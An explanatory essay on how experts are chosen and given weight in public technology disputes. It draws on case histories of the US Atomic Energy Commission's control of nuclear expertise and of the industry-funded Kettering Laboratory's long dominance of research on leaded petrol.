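# How experts are selected and represented in public debates: lessons from past technology controversies

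## What it means to select and represent experts

Experts take part in nearly every public dispute over a new technology, because few citizens, lawmakers or judges can check for themselves whether a reactor is safe or an engineered microbe will spread. Somebody has to choose which experts to hear (selection) and how much room to give each expert's view in a committee's report, a hearing or a news story (representation). Both are hard because the people who know most about a technology are often the people who build it.

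An *expert community* is a group of specialists who share training, funders or employers and who review one another's work. It is *dominant* when it supplies nearly all the testimony, advice and quotations on a question. A community may dominate because it knows the subject best, so dominance does not prove that it is wrong.

### From the laboratory to the newspaper

A claim such as "this reactor is safe enough" begins as an engineer's calculation. Selection has already occurred by then, because an employer hired the engineer and a funder paid for the work. Funders also shape which kinds of expert exist ten years later. In *Making Sense of Science* (2017), Cornelia Dean, a former science editor of *The New York Times*, recalled being troubled as a young editor during the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because the experts she relied on were "people who made their living from nuclear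 power". She did not think they lied, but an engineer who voiced doubts about the whole enterprise risked putting himself out of business.

The calculation next goes to a meeting of specialists. The organisers choose the guests and usually set the agenda, so they decide who speaks and which doubts are considered relevant. The next stage is an advisory committee, which a government or public body appoints to give it expert advice. In the United States, the head of the agency generally makes the final decision on who serves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023).

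When regulators hold hearings on licensing a reactor, an opponent may take part as an intervenor, an outside party with the right to question witnesses. In Congress, committees decide whom to call to their hearings. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2022) assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at them, about ten per hearing. They found that partisan considerations can affect how much a committee turns to outsiders and which ones it picks.

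Finally, *sourcing* is a reporter's choice of whom to consult, quote or name. In 1998 Dean's newspaper ran a front-page story on the cancer researcher Judah Folkman, who was careful to claim success only in mice. The story also quoted James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicting that Folkman would cure cancer within two years. Watson did not work on tumours, so he lacked contributory expertise, meaning enough skill in the field to add to its knowledge. Yet readers remembered his prediction, and Dean later wished that the paper had not cited him as an expert.

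These choices compound, because each person choosing experts draws mostly on those whom earlier choices made visible. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 100 specialists doubt that a reactor is safe enough, and a doubter is half as likely as a supporter to be selected at each of four stages (meeting, committee, hearing and news story). The odds of meeting a doubter start at 1 to 4 and halve at each stage, ending at 1 to 64. Doubters make up a fifth of the field but supply under two per cent of the quotations, even though the bias at any one stage is much smaller.

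### Three kinds of balance

The usual remedy is to ask for a balanced panel, but "balanced" can mean three different things. *Balance of views* means including people who hold the main rival positions on the question. *Balance of disciplines* means including every relevant field. *Balance of interests* means including people whose money, work or safety the outcome affects in different ways.

Suppose a ministry appoints a panel of ten people to judge a new reactor beside a town. It could pick ten reactor engineers from the firm that built the plant, five who trust the emergency cooling system and five who do not. The panel would include both views, but none of its members would know what radiation does to tissue or how long an evacuation takes, and all ten would be paid by the builder.

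The ministry could instead appoint ten experts who together cover every relevant field, including a metallurgist, a seismologist, a radiation biologist, a statistician and an evacuation planner. If all ten are consultants to the builder and already think the plant is safe, the panel is balanced by discipline but not by interests or views. Or the ministry could appoint only reactor engineers, but with different stakes in the plant: one works for the builder, one owns shares in a rival gas supplier, one farms next to the fence, and several live downwind. If they have all already reached the same verdict, the panel is balanced only by interests.

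None of the definitions requires equal numbers of experts for each position, so a panel can include a position held by one specialist in twenty without giving it half the seats.

Rules for expert committees differ in the kind of balance they require. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the US law on advisory committees, requires a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, go further. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) tells those who appoint a committee to consider disciplines, perspectives and the communities with a stake in the outcome. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, objected to the balance of a provisional Academies committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in research.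 Three of the committee's four assigned questions concerned methods that need no animals, but by the group's count in *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, 10 of the 13 members had used animals in research and only three had any expertise in the alternatives.

### Conflict of interest and prior opinion

A *conflict of interest* is a financial or similar tie that could impair a person's judgement on the question at hand. For example, an engineer who owns shares in the company building a reactor has a conflict of interest. Having published the opinion that the reactor's cooling system is inadequate is not a conflict of interest, though opponents will tend to call an engineer biased in either case.

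Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offered tests for distinguishing conflicts of interest from other interests. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict. An engineer can sell shares, for example, but cannot discard a training in metallurgy. A conflict also biases a person in a predictable direction. A shareholder gains from only one answer, whereas a scientist who wants fame may find it with either. Finally, a sponsor can influence a whole field by paying for its research.

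The National Academies draw the line in much the same place. They bar a candidate with a current financial conflict, but they may appoint one with strong views who remains open to changing them, and may add members with contrasting views. Their earlier policy, which Pielke (2010) reproduced in *NAS on COI*, defined a conflict as "something more than individual bias". The Academies make an exception, which they must disclose, when they judge a conflict unavoidable because they can find no available person who has the necessary expertise and no tie. Where one industry employs nearly everyone who understands a machine, this exception could become the usual way onto the committee.

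Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, dispute this distinction. They argue that the wish for status or prestige can also conflict with a professional's duties, that it may influence behaviour more than money does, and that the two are often intertwined. This is plausible as psychology, but it causes problems when an institution uses it as grounds for removing experts. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of recusals from US drug advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every recusal led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to step aside for supporting a product. Because removing people for their opinions is an easy way to remove dissent, it seems safer to exclude only those with financial conflicts and to balance a strong opinion by adding someone with a different one. This fits *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), in which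 the GAO, Congress's auditor, treated independence as a matter for the individual adviser and balance as a matter for the committee as a whole.

An expert's tie to an interested party does not prove the expert's claim false, either. Dean points out that people who reject climate science or evolution routinely dismiss whole fields as vested interests.

### Four questions inside one claim

The claim "This reactor is safe enough" involves at least four questions: what the facts are, how uncertain they are, what risk is acceptable, and who should decide.

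The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and so belonged to the nuclear community, distinguished some of these in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Engineers can establish, and agree, that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed when the turbine tripped and there were no further counter-measures. But well-qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Weinberg called such questions *trans-scientific*, meaning that they are questions of fact and can be stated in scientific language, but science cannot answer them.

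Weinberg's reasons were practical. Analysts put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only about one accident expected in that time. The alternative is to add up the failure rates of components, which works only if the analysts have thought of every way a reactor could fail. Low doses of radiation raise a similar difficulty. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent, and detecting that with 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair, and it matters for selecting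 experts because questions of the second kind may return to specialists as methods improve.

When experts can't settle a question, they can still say where the evidence stops. Weinberg thought this was their most important duty in such debates, and that they performed it badly. He wrote that in the dispute over low-level radiation, with John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin on one side and most other nuclear scientists on the other, neither side was quite willing to call the question unresolvable.

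What risk is acceptable is a question of value. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes a typical estimate that a reactor's worst accident would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths a year, the same as for a machine with a one-in-2,000 chance each year of killing one person. Measurement cannot settle whether a town should regard the two as equally bad.

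Regulators have sometimes openly addressed how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, then ran a two-year evaluation before adopting goals that "broadly define an acceptable level of radiological risk", according to its *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). The goals aim to limit the added risk of death near a plant to 0.1 per cent of the comparable risks that people already run, though no experiment could have shown that this was a better limit than one per cent.

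At other times one decision raises both kinds of question. In July 2026 the same commission was proposing to drop the rule that operators keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the maximum doses unchanged (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The president had ordered the agency to adopt "science-based" limits. How much harm low doses do is a factual question, although *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) describes how hard it is to separate cancers caused by such doses from other cancers. Science cannot settle how much an operator should spend to reduce exposure further below the limit, even if biologists and engineers can estimate the costs and gains.

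Technical skill does not settle who should decide. Weinberg argued that when experts disagree and the results affect everyone, the public has a right to take part in the decision, and that scientists "have no monopoly on wisdom".

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2017) doubts that experts keep facts and values apart in a heated dispute, because their policy preferences seem largely to determine what they take the facts to be. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker 1981) describes a more hopeful case. The sociologist Allan Mazur refereed by post between experts who had fought for three years, almost without direct contact, over the health effects of high-voltage power lines. The critics, Marino and Becker, first listed among their claims that nobody could show the effects to be harmless, which no study could refute. After one round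 of criticism, they replaced it with predictions about growth, stress and behaviour in people who lived near a line for five years. The exchange also showed that one opponent had never held a view they had attributed to him. The case suggests that a referee can separate facts from values well enough to make the factual claims testable, though it was a single dispute and the critics wrote the paper with Mazur.

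### Two opposite errors

Mazur then tried to arrange a debate on the testable list, but the experts who considered the lines safe refused. One feared that a public hearing would lend Marino's arguments "scientific credence" they did not deserve. People outside the field cannot tell whether this refusal was a sensible response to weak arguments or shut out a competent critic whose arguments were sound.

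Selection can go wrong by excluding competent dissent or by creating *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when evidence and expert opinion strongly favour one. A simple rule against either error tends to produce the other. An editor who always quotes a dissenter will sometimes include a critic who is right, but will also give half of the story to a view that one specialist in fifty holds. An editor who quotes only people whom the field respects avoids this, but may exclude a sound critic who lacks that respect, especially where one employer pays most of the field. *Weight-of-evidence reporting* is meant to avoid both errors by presenting a disagreement together with how much evidence and expert support each side has. Researchers have tested it in experiments, but it depends on someone being able to judge how strong that evidence and support are.

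In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that their colleagues had pushed to open technical decisions to more people, to make those decisions more legitimate, but had no grounds for deciding where participation should stop.

### What a handful of cases can show

Nuclear power, genetic engineering and leaded petrol are useful cases because people fought over them in public and left records of who took part. But this also makes them a biased sample. Where a narrow group of experts got a technology right and nobody objected, there were no hearings to transcribe and little for historians to write about. Leaded petrol is included because the dominant view proved wrong, so it can show that this happens, and how, but not how often.

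Even from a few cases chosen without bias, we could learn little about how often dominant experts are wrong. If someone drew five technology disputes at random and found that the dominant experts had been right in all five, their true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Comparing controversies helps somewhat to separate general patterns from those specific to one technology. Mazur's *Disputes Between Experts* (1973) compared the nuclear controversy with the 1950s dispute over fluoride in drinking water, and a pattern found in both is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of reactors. Causes are harder to establish. Weinberg noted that American reactors had containment shells, the outer structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, while Soviet pressurised-water reactors had until recently lacked them. He gave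 some of the credit to the American public's access to the debate. He also conceded that a single influential advisory committee on reactor safety could explain the whole difference, and nobody could test this by rerunning either country's history without it.

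## How the US Atomic Energy Commission came to employ most nuclear experts

In the 1950s and 1960s, most Americans who understood reactors worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or for the companies and universities it hired. The Commission also promoted nuclear power and decided whether each new reactor was safe enough to build. This arrangement grew out of two laws, the first of which Congress wrote mainly to keep control of the atomic bomb.

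### Monopoly and secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) and of the plants that produced and used it. The Act also created a class of secret information called "restricted data" and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the Commission or its contractors (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). An engineer who wanted to work on reactors therefore needed the government's fuel and its clearance to read the data. Mazuzan and Walker were staff historians at the agency that later took over the Commission's safety duties, though they wrote that the agency placed no restrictions on them.

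The Commission itself stayed small. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that in 1952 it had about 6,700 employees while its contractors had about 135,000, or 20 for each civil servant, and that the figures had changed little by 1969. General Electric, Union Carbide and DuPont ran the plants that made bomb materials. The University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, groups of universities ran Argonne and Brookhaven, and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, the laboratory that Alvin Weinberg directed. These totals include production workers as well as scientists, so they do not show how many experts the Commission paid. But a physicist on a university's payroll could depend on the Commission's money as much as one of its own officials did.

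Congress supervised the Commission through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and Congress usually passed what it recommended. The journalist William Lanouette (1985) argued that the committee's monopoly, combined with the Commission's later duty both to promote and to regulate nuclear power, excluded outside scrutiny. In an early example he gives, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Commission's main advisory committee, drafted a statement in 1947 that the technical problems of commercial nuclear power would take "decades" to solve. Lewis Strauss, then one of the five commissioners, thought such candour might discourage Congress from funding research. The final version said only that it could be 20 years before the atom supplied "any considerable portion" of the world's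 electricity. The change was slight, but Congress had few other specialists to ask about nuclear power.

### Three duties in one agency

By 1954 officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to master civilian nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act opened the technical data to industry and allowed private companies to own reactors. It left the Commission to develop weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these duties were hard to separate but proved incompatible when a single agency carried them out.

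The commissioners paid attention to safety because they knew that one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they were under more pressure to get reactors built. The Joint Committee noticed at once if companies were not building them, and a 1956 bill ordering the Commission to build six itself failed only narrowly. An unanswered safety question might never lead to an accident. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock conclude that officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that reactors would be built.

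### The Detroit permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders are meant to make more fuel than they consume, and engineers knew much less about them than about water-cooled reactors. The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside consultants, reviewed the plan and reported privately that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would not endanger the public. Its members also doubted that the company could answer their questions on its own schedule.

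The public learned of this through two slips. In June, while Strauss, by now the Commission's chairman, was defending his budget, a congressman accused the company of having no intention of building. Strauss replied that he had been invited to the ground-breaking on 8 August and would attend, although the Commission had not yet ruled on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' conclusion while arguing for more research money. The Joint Committee asked for the report, but the Commission would provide it only if the members kept it confidential, and they refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the Commission turned him down.

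The Commission's own staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who thought that waiting might delay an important programme. In the majority's defence, they labelled the permit "conditional", and the company would still need a licence to operate the reactor. However, it is harder to refuse that licence once a company has paid for and built the reactor.

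Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, had his staff study whether a separate agency should regulate safety. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have difficulty recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Anderson instead got Congress to give the safeguards committee a basis in law, make its reports on licensing cases public, and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

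The car workers' union sued to stop the Detroit reactor, and the Supreme Court sided with the Commission by seven votes to two. In 1966, three months after the reactor went on line, part of its core melted. The advisers had said only that nobody knew enough to give an assurance of safety, so the accident does not show that they had predicted correctly.

The doubts came from expert consultants whom the Commission itself had chosen. The Commission's power lay in deciding who heard those doubts. They became public because two commissioners disclosed them, and because the Democrats on the Joint Committee were already quarrelling with Strauss over whether government or industry should build reactors.

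### An accident study and its sequel

The insurance bill raised the question of how much damage an accident could do, so the Joint Committee asked the Commission for a study. WASH-740, also known as the Brookhaven Report, was published in 1957. It estimated that the worst accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, but stressed that the chance of such an accident was remote. Under the insurance law that Congress passed that year, private insurers and the government would together cover up to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

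Reactors then grew much larger, and the Commission had the study updated in 1965 but did not publish the update. The worst-case estimate rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The insurance would have covered about 3 per cent of that damage.

There was an argument for caution, because the original study had not properly calculated how likely the worst case was, and a figure of 45,000 deaths without a probability would have frightened people without helping them judge the risk. But the Commission could have published the figure with a warning about the missing probability, as it had done with its 1957 figures. Instead, the only official estimate in print was for reactors far smaller than those utilities were ordering. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts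 Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, wanted to know in 1971 what an accident at a modern reactor would do, its members had to scale up the 1957 figures themselves, although the Commission's experts had done a similar calculation six years earlier.

### Where the safety money went

The Commission also controlled which safety questions its laboratories had the money to study. From the mid-1960s, the engineer Milton Shaw ran the division that both developed new reactors and funded nearly all research on reactor safety. Shaw's priority was the breeder reactor, which the Commission's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

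Robert Gillette, a reporter for the journal *Science*, found that from 1965 to 1968 the Commission diverted or failed to spend $12 million of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research, or 8.5 per cent of the total. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter sympathetic to the Commission's critics, reports his findings. These figures imply a total of about $141 million, most of which went to safety. But much of that was spent on safety systems for future breeder reactors, which left less for the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying.

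The timing made this worse. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge, a former member of the safeguards committee, concluded that a melting core could break through the containment building of a large reactor if the emergency cooling failed. The cooling system had therefore become the public's main protection, but engineers had barely tested it. The safeguards committee and the Commission's regulatory staff both complained about the diversion of funds, without success. Between 1965 and 1970 the number of regulators grew by about half while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each had nearly five times as much work. When small experiments in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed, the Commission at first withheld the results even from the Joint Committee, and the dispute continued in long public hearings.

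### Gofman and Tamplin

The best-known dissenters of the period, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, were also insiders who worked at the Commission-funded Livermore laboratory. Gofman was a physician and nuclear chemist whose doctorate Seaborg had supervised. In the autumn of 1969 the two men argued that if everyone in the United States received the radiation dose that the Commission permitted for the population, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Gofman called the existing rules "legalized murder". The two men first asked for limits ten times stricter, and later for no radioactive releases at all.

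The Commission objected that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of high doses, and pointed out that the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a power plant's fence. Most radiation specialists agreed that the two men had greatly overstated the danger from nuclear plants.

Later evidence supports Gofman and Tamplin on the first point and the Commission on the second. The limit for the average dose to the population was 0.17 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) a year, which comes to 34 million person-rem for 200 million people. In 2006 a committee of the National Academies estimated that a dose of 10 rem would eventually cause cancer in about one person in 100, or one cancer for every 1,000 person-rem. At that rate, each year of exposure at the limit would lead to about 34,000 cancers, close to the figure of 32,000. An earlier Academies committee, in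 1972, preferred a lower estimate of about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 15,000, but it too considered the limit unnecessarily high. Both committees extrapolated from higher doses, as Gofman and Tamplin had, and the effect of very small doses remains uncertain.

However, the population never received anything like the permitted dose from nuclear plants. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of that allowed in gases. Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was reasonable for what the rules allowed but did not reflect what the industry was doing.

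In June 1971 the Commission proposed design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. It still rejected the two men's estimates and presented the change as an extra margin of protection that would reassure the public. Most plants' releases were already close to the new figure. Industry representatives and many radiation specialists protested anyway, while critics doubted that the Commission would enforce it.

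According to Gofman's later account, the laboratory took away most of Tamplin's research staff, and the Commission stopped funding Gofman's work on chromosomes and cancer. In 1971 Gofman founded the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigned for a moratorium on nuclear power and had four Nobel laureates on its board. A scientist at another laboratory deciding whether to speak up could see both the stricter limits and how Gofman and Tamplin had been treated.

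### Why the experts split

It is surprising that the dispute became public, given how much the Commission controlled. In *Chain Reaction* (1991), the historian Brian Balogh seeks to explain how American experts gained such political authority after the war and why they lost it in the 1970s. He argues that increasing specialisation divided the Commission's experts, and that their disagreements spread the dispute beyond the agency and into public view.

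A bomb programme could rely on physicists and engineers who shared a goal, but licensing large reactors near cities also required people who knew about metal fatigue, earthquakes, fish or cancer. Each group saw risks that the reactor designers had treated as minor. In the episodes above, the safeguards committee warned about melting cores, and Gofman and Tamplin worked in the life sciences at a weapons laboratory. In June 1971 the Commission cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge on how fuel rods behave when they overheat, soon after they began to give troubling results. The laboratory's own director of nuclear safety research wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded".

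But much of the opposition had other sources. Fallout from weapons tests had made people afraid of radiation by the late 1950s. In the early 1960s, local protesters helped stop reactors planned for New York City and for Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. In May 1969, some months before Gofman and Tamplin made their claim, Minnesota limited a plant's radioactive releases to about 3 per cent of what the Commission allowed. That same year, *Sports Illustrated* attacked the Commission over the hot water that power plants discharged into rivers, a problem the Commission had said it had no legal authority to regulate. The Vietnam War had also damaged trust in government. Specialisation therefore better explains where the critics found credible witnesses than why so many people were ready to listen to them.

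By then the Commission's dominance was also harming its own side. After hearing Victor Bond, a radiation expert from Brookhaven, debate one of the Commission's critics, a student said that Bond sounded good but "we can't believe him. He works for the government." Bond may well have been right, but there were few equally qualified people without government ties who could have confirmed it.

### Who else could have judged?

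The Commission's defenders could reply that hardly anyone else had the knowledge, which was largely true of reactor engineering in the 1950s. The Joint Committee's staff rejected a separate regulator for this reason in 1956, and such an agency would have had to hire from the laboratories and companies it was supposed to check. Outsiders were still at a disadvantage 15 years later. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who became the Union of Concerned Scientists' chief technical critic, admitted that when the group published its first report on emergency cooling in 1971, he was unsure of even the most basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor.

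But the government had partly caused the shortage itself, because until 1954 the law kept the data from almost anyone who did not work on the programme. Once the civilian documents were open, outsiders could learn quickly. Within a few months, Kendall and two colleagues, one of them an economist, found that the Commission had calculated cooling on the assumption that fuel rods would keep their shape during an accident, although rods had swelled and ruptured in tests at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge scientists shared many of their doubts. The reply was weaker from the start on radiation, because physicians and X-ray specialists had studied its hazards for decades before the Commission existed.

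An agency has good reason to employ the few people who understand a technology, but that doesn't justify keeping their reports from a state governor or letting the man in charge of the breeder reactor decide how much to spend on checking other reactors.

### The end of the Commission

James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg in 1971, told industry executives that October not to expect the Commission to fight their political battles. He described it as a referee. In May 1973 his successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks at her demand. She chose Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the safeguards committee, to run the research.

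Critics had long argued that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to police it, but the oil embargo of 1973 was what moved the government to act. President Nixon wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster, so separating the two roles appealed both to critics concerned about safety and to people who wanted more reactors sooner. In 1974 Congress split the Commission in two. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over developing nuclear energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, took over safety.

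The new regulator had no duty to promote reactors, and Walker and Wellock judge that this made its safety decisions harder to override. But it did the same licensing work as the old regulatory staff and drew on the same expert community. Its first major publication on accident risk was the WASH-1400 study of October 1975, which the old Commission had ordered three years earlier and helped to staff.

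## How one industry-funded laboratory set the terms on leaded petrol

A single university laboratory in Cincinnati dominated the American study of lead poisoning for decades, much as the Atomic Energy Commission dominated its own field, but without the Commission's legal monopoly or vast payroll. Lead and petrol companies paid for most of the laboratory's work. Its director, the physician Robert Kehoe, maintained that lead from car exhausts posed no danger to the public. He was wrong, but 40 years passed before a scientist with independent data challenged him effectively.

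In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped petrol engines from "knocking", which made more powerful and economical engines possible. The company and its partners began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 under the name "ethyl". The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had already asked about its effect on public health and learned that the makers had no experimental data. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a later contract gave the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which marketed the product, the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication.

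In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant processing tetraethyl lead in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the makers suspended sales, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington.

### The 1925 conference

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists participants from the companies, the American Federation of Labor, and state and city health departments, as well as medical scientists from Harvard, Yale, Columbia and Johns Hopkins. The meeting therefore had a fair balance of views and interests, but it lasted less than eight hours, partly because the professors had come at their own expense and could not stay. The industry had paid for all three sets of experimental results presented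 there, which came from the Bureau of Mines, a Columbia researcher and Kehoe.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, told the conference that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that rarely produced striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that had become entirely safe. A factory could control its conditions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as Britain had done during the war after a solvent used on fighter planes killed 12 workers.

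Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that a person in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority estimated that a milligram a day was almost certain to cause distinct poisoning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech Henderson gave a month earlier, in which he predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting tetraethyl lead in all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof before sales resumed that this was not poisonous. By the early 1970s the annual amount was over 270,000 tons.

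Kehoe, whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the hazards in its plants, replied that such a useful product should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". He promised that the companies would stop selling it at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Aub's rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market until it was proved safe, whereas Kehoe's allowed the companies to sell it until it was proved harmful. The evidence available in 1925 could not prove either, so the choice of rule determined whether the companies could sell it.

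Two public health experts drafted a resolution calling for a halt to sales until an expert committee had reported. The company had already stopped sales voluntarily, and its representatives objected to a demand that it do so. The final resolution only endorsed the company's decision to stop "temporarily", but it did require the committee's investigation to be funded entirely with public money.

### Seven months and 252 men

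Cumming appointed six university scientists and a state health officer. They first met in June 1925 and signed their report the following January. The investigators studied men in Ohio, where the companies had first sold the fuel widely. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes 77 drivers and 57 garage and filling-station workers who used or handled leaded petrol. For comparison, the investigators examined 57 men who did similar work with ordinary petrol and 61 who faced a known lead hazard in industry. They examined no women or children, and none of the men had been exposed to the fuel for as long as three years.

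A sample of this size could easily miss a serious problem. If leaded petrol had made one exposed man in 45 ill, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance that a group of 134 exposed men contained no cases. The study also could not detect diseases that take decades to develop.

In the same bulletin, the committee members (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol under proper regulation, but warned that they had studied few people for a short time and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress to continue it.

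The government did not continue the research. Kehoe wrote that such extensive studies should continue at the industry's expense, and the Ethyl Corporation and scientists it employed did the later research. In January 1959 a committee advising the U.S. Public Health Service spent two days considering whether refiners could raise the maximum dose of tetraethyl lead by a third. Its members prepared by reading the 1925 proceedings, the 1926 report and other scientific publications.

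### The laboratory in Cincinnati

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. Charles Kettering, the General Motors research chief, opened the Kettering Laboratory with support from Ethyl, DuPont and others, and Kehoe directed it from 1930 to 1965.

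Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director from 1925 to 1958. In a letter to the university's president, he called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject". In 1966 he told senators that makers and distributors of lead additives had sponsored most of the research.

He argued that lead is a natural part of the human body and that the body copes with it below a certain threshold. Since nobody had found members of the public above that threshold because of petrol, he said, critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. The first claim supported the others, because a substance that people have always carried seems unlikely to hurt them in small amounts.

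### Was the lead natural?

Kehoe found lead in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and concluded that it was normal. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated these men, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. According to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes and dismissed it. Herbert Needleman, a physician, campaigned for stricter lead standards, so he was not a neutral historian of the dispute.

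A comparison group can show the effect of an exposure only if its members were not exposed themselves. Kehoe had met this problem before. At the 1925 conference he reported that his untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as those he had treated with leaded petrol, because dust from returned cans of the concentrated fluid had reached their quarters. He admitted that this had spoiled the experiment.

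Kehoe was right that ordinary people carried lead, which Aub had denied in 1925, but he wrongly inferred that because lead was common in people, it was natural. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and his chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and reagents. He then measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. Other laboratories could not establish a natural level because their equipment added lead to every sample.

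In 1965 Patterson estimated in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe, who reviewed the manuscript at the journal's request, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that readers could see the faults for themselves.

Kehoe had a point about Patterson's training, because Patterson's measurements established how much lead people carried but not that it was making them ill. But determining what level was natural required contributory expertise in measuring traces of lead, and Patterson was ahead of the toxicologists in that. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate of 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood before industry. The average American child in 1978 had 15 micrograms per decilitre, more than 900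 times as much.

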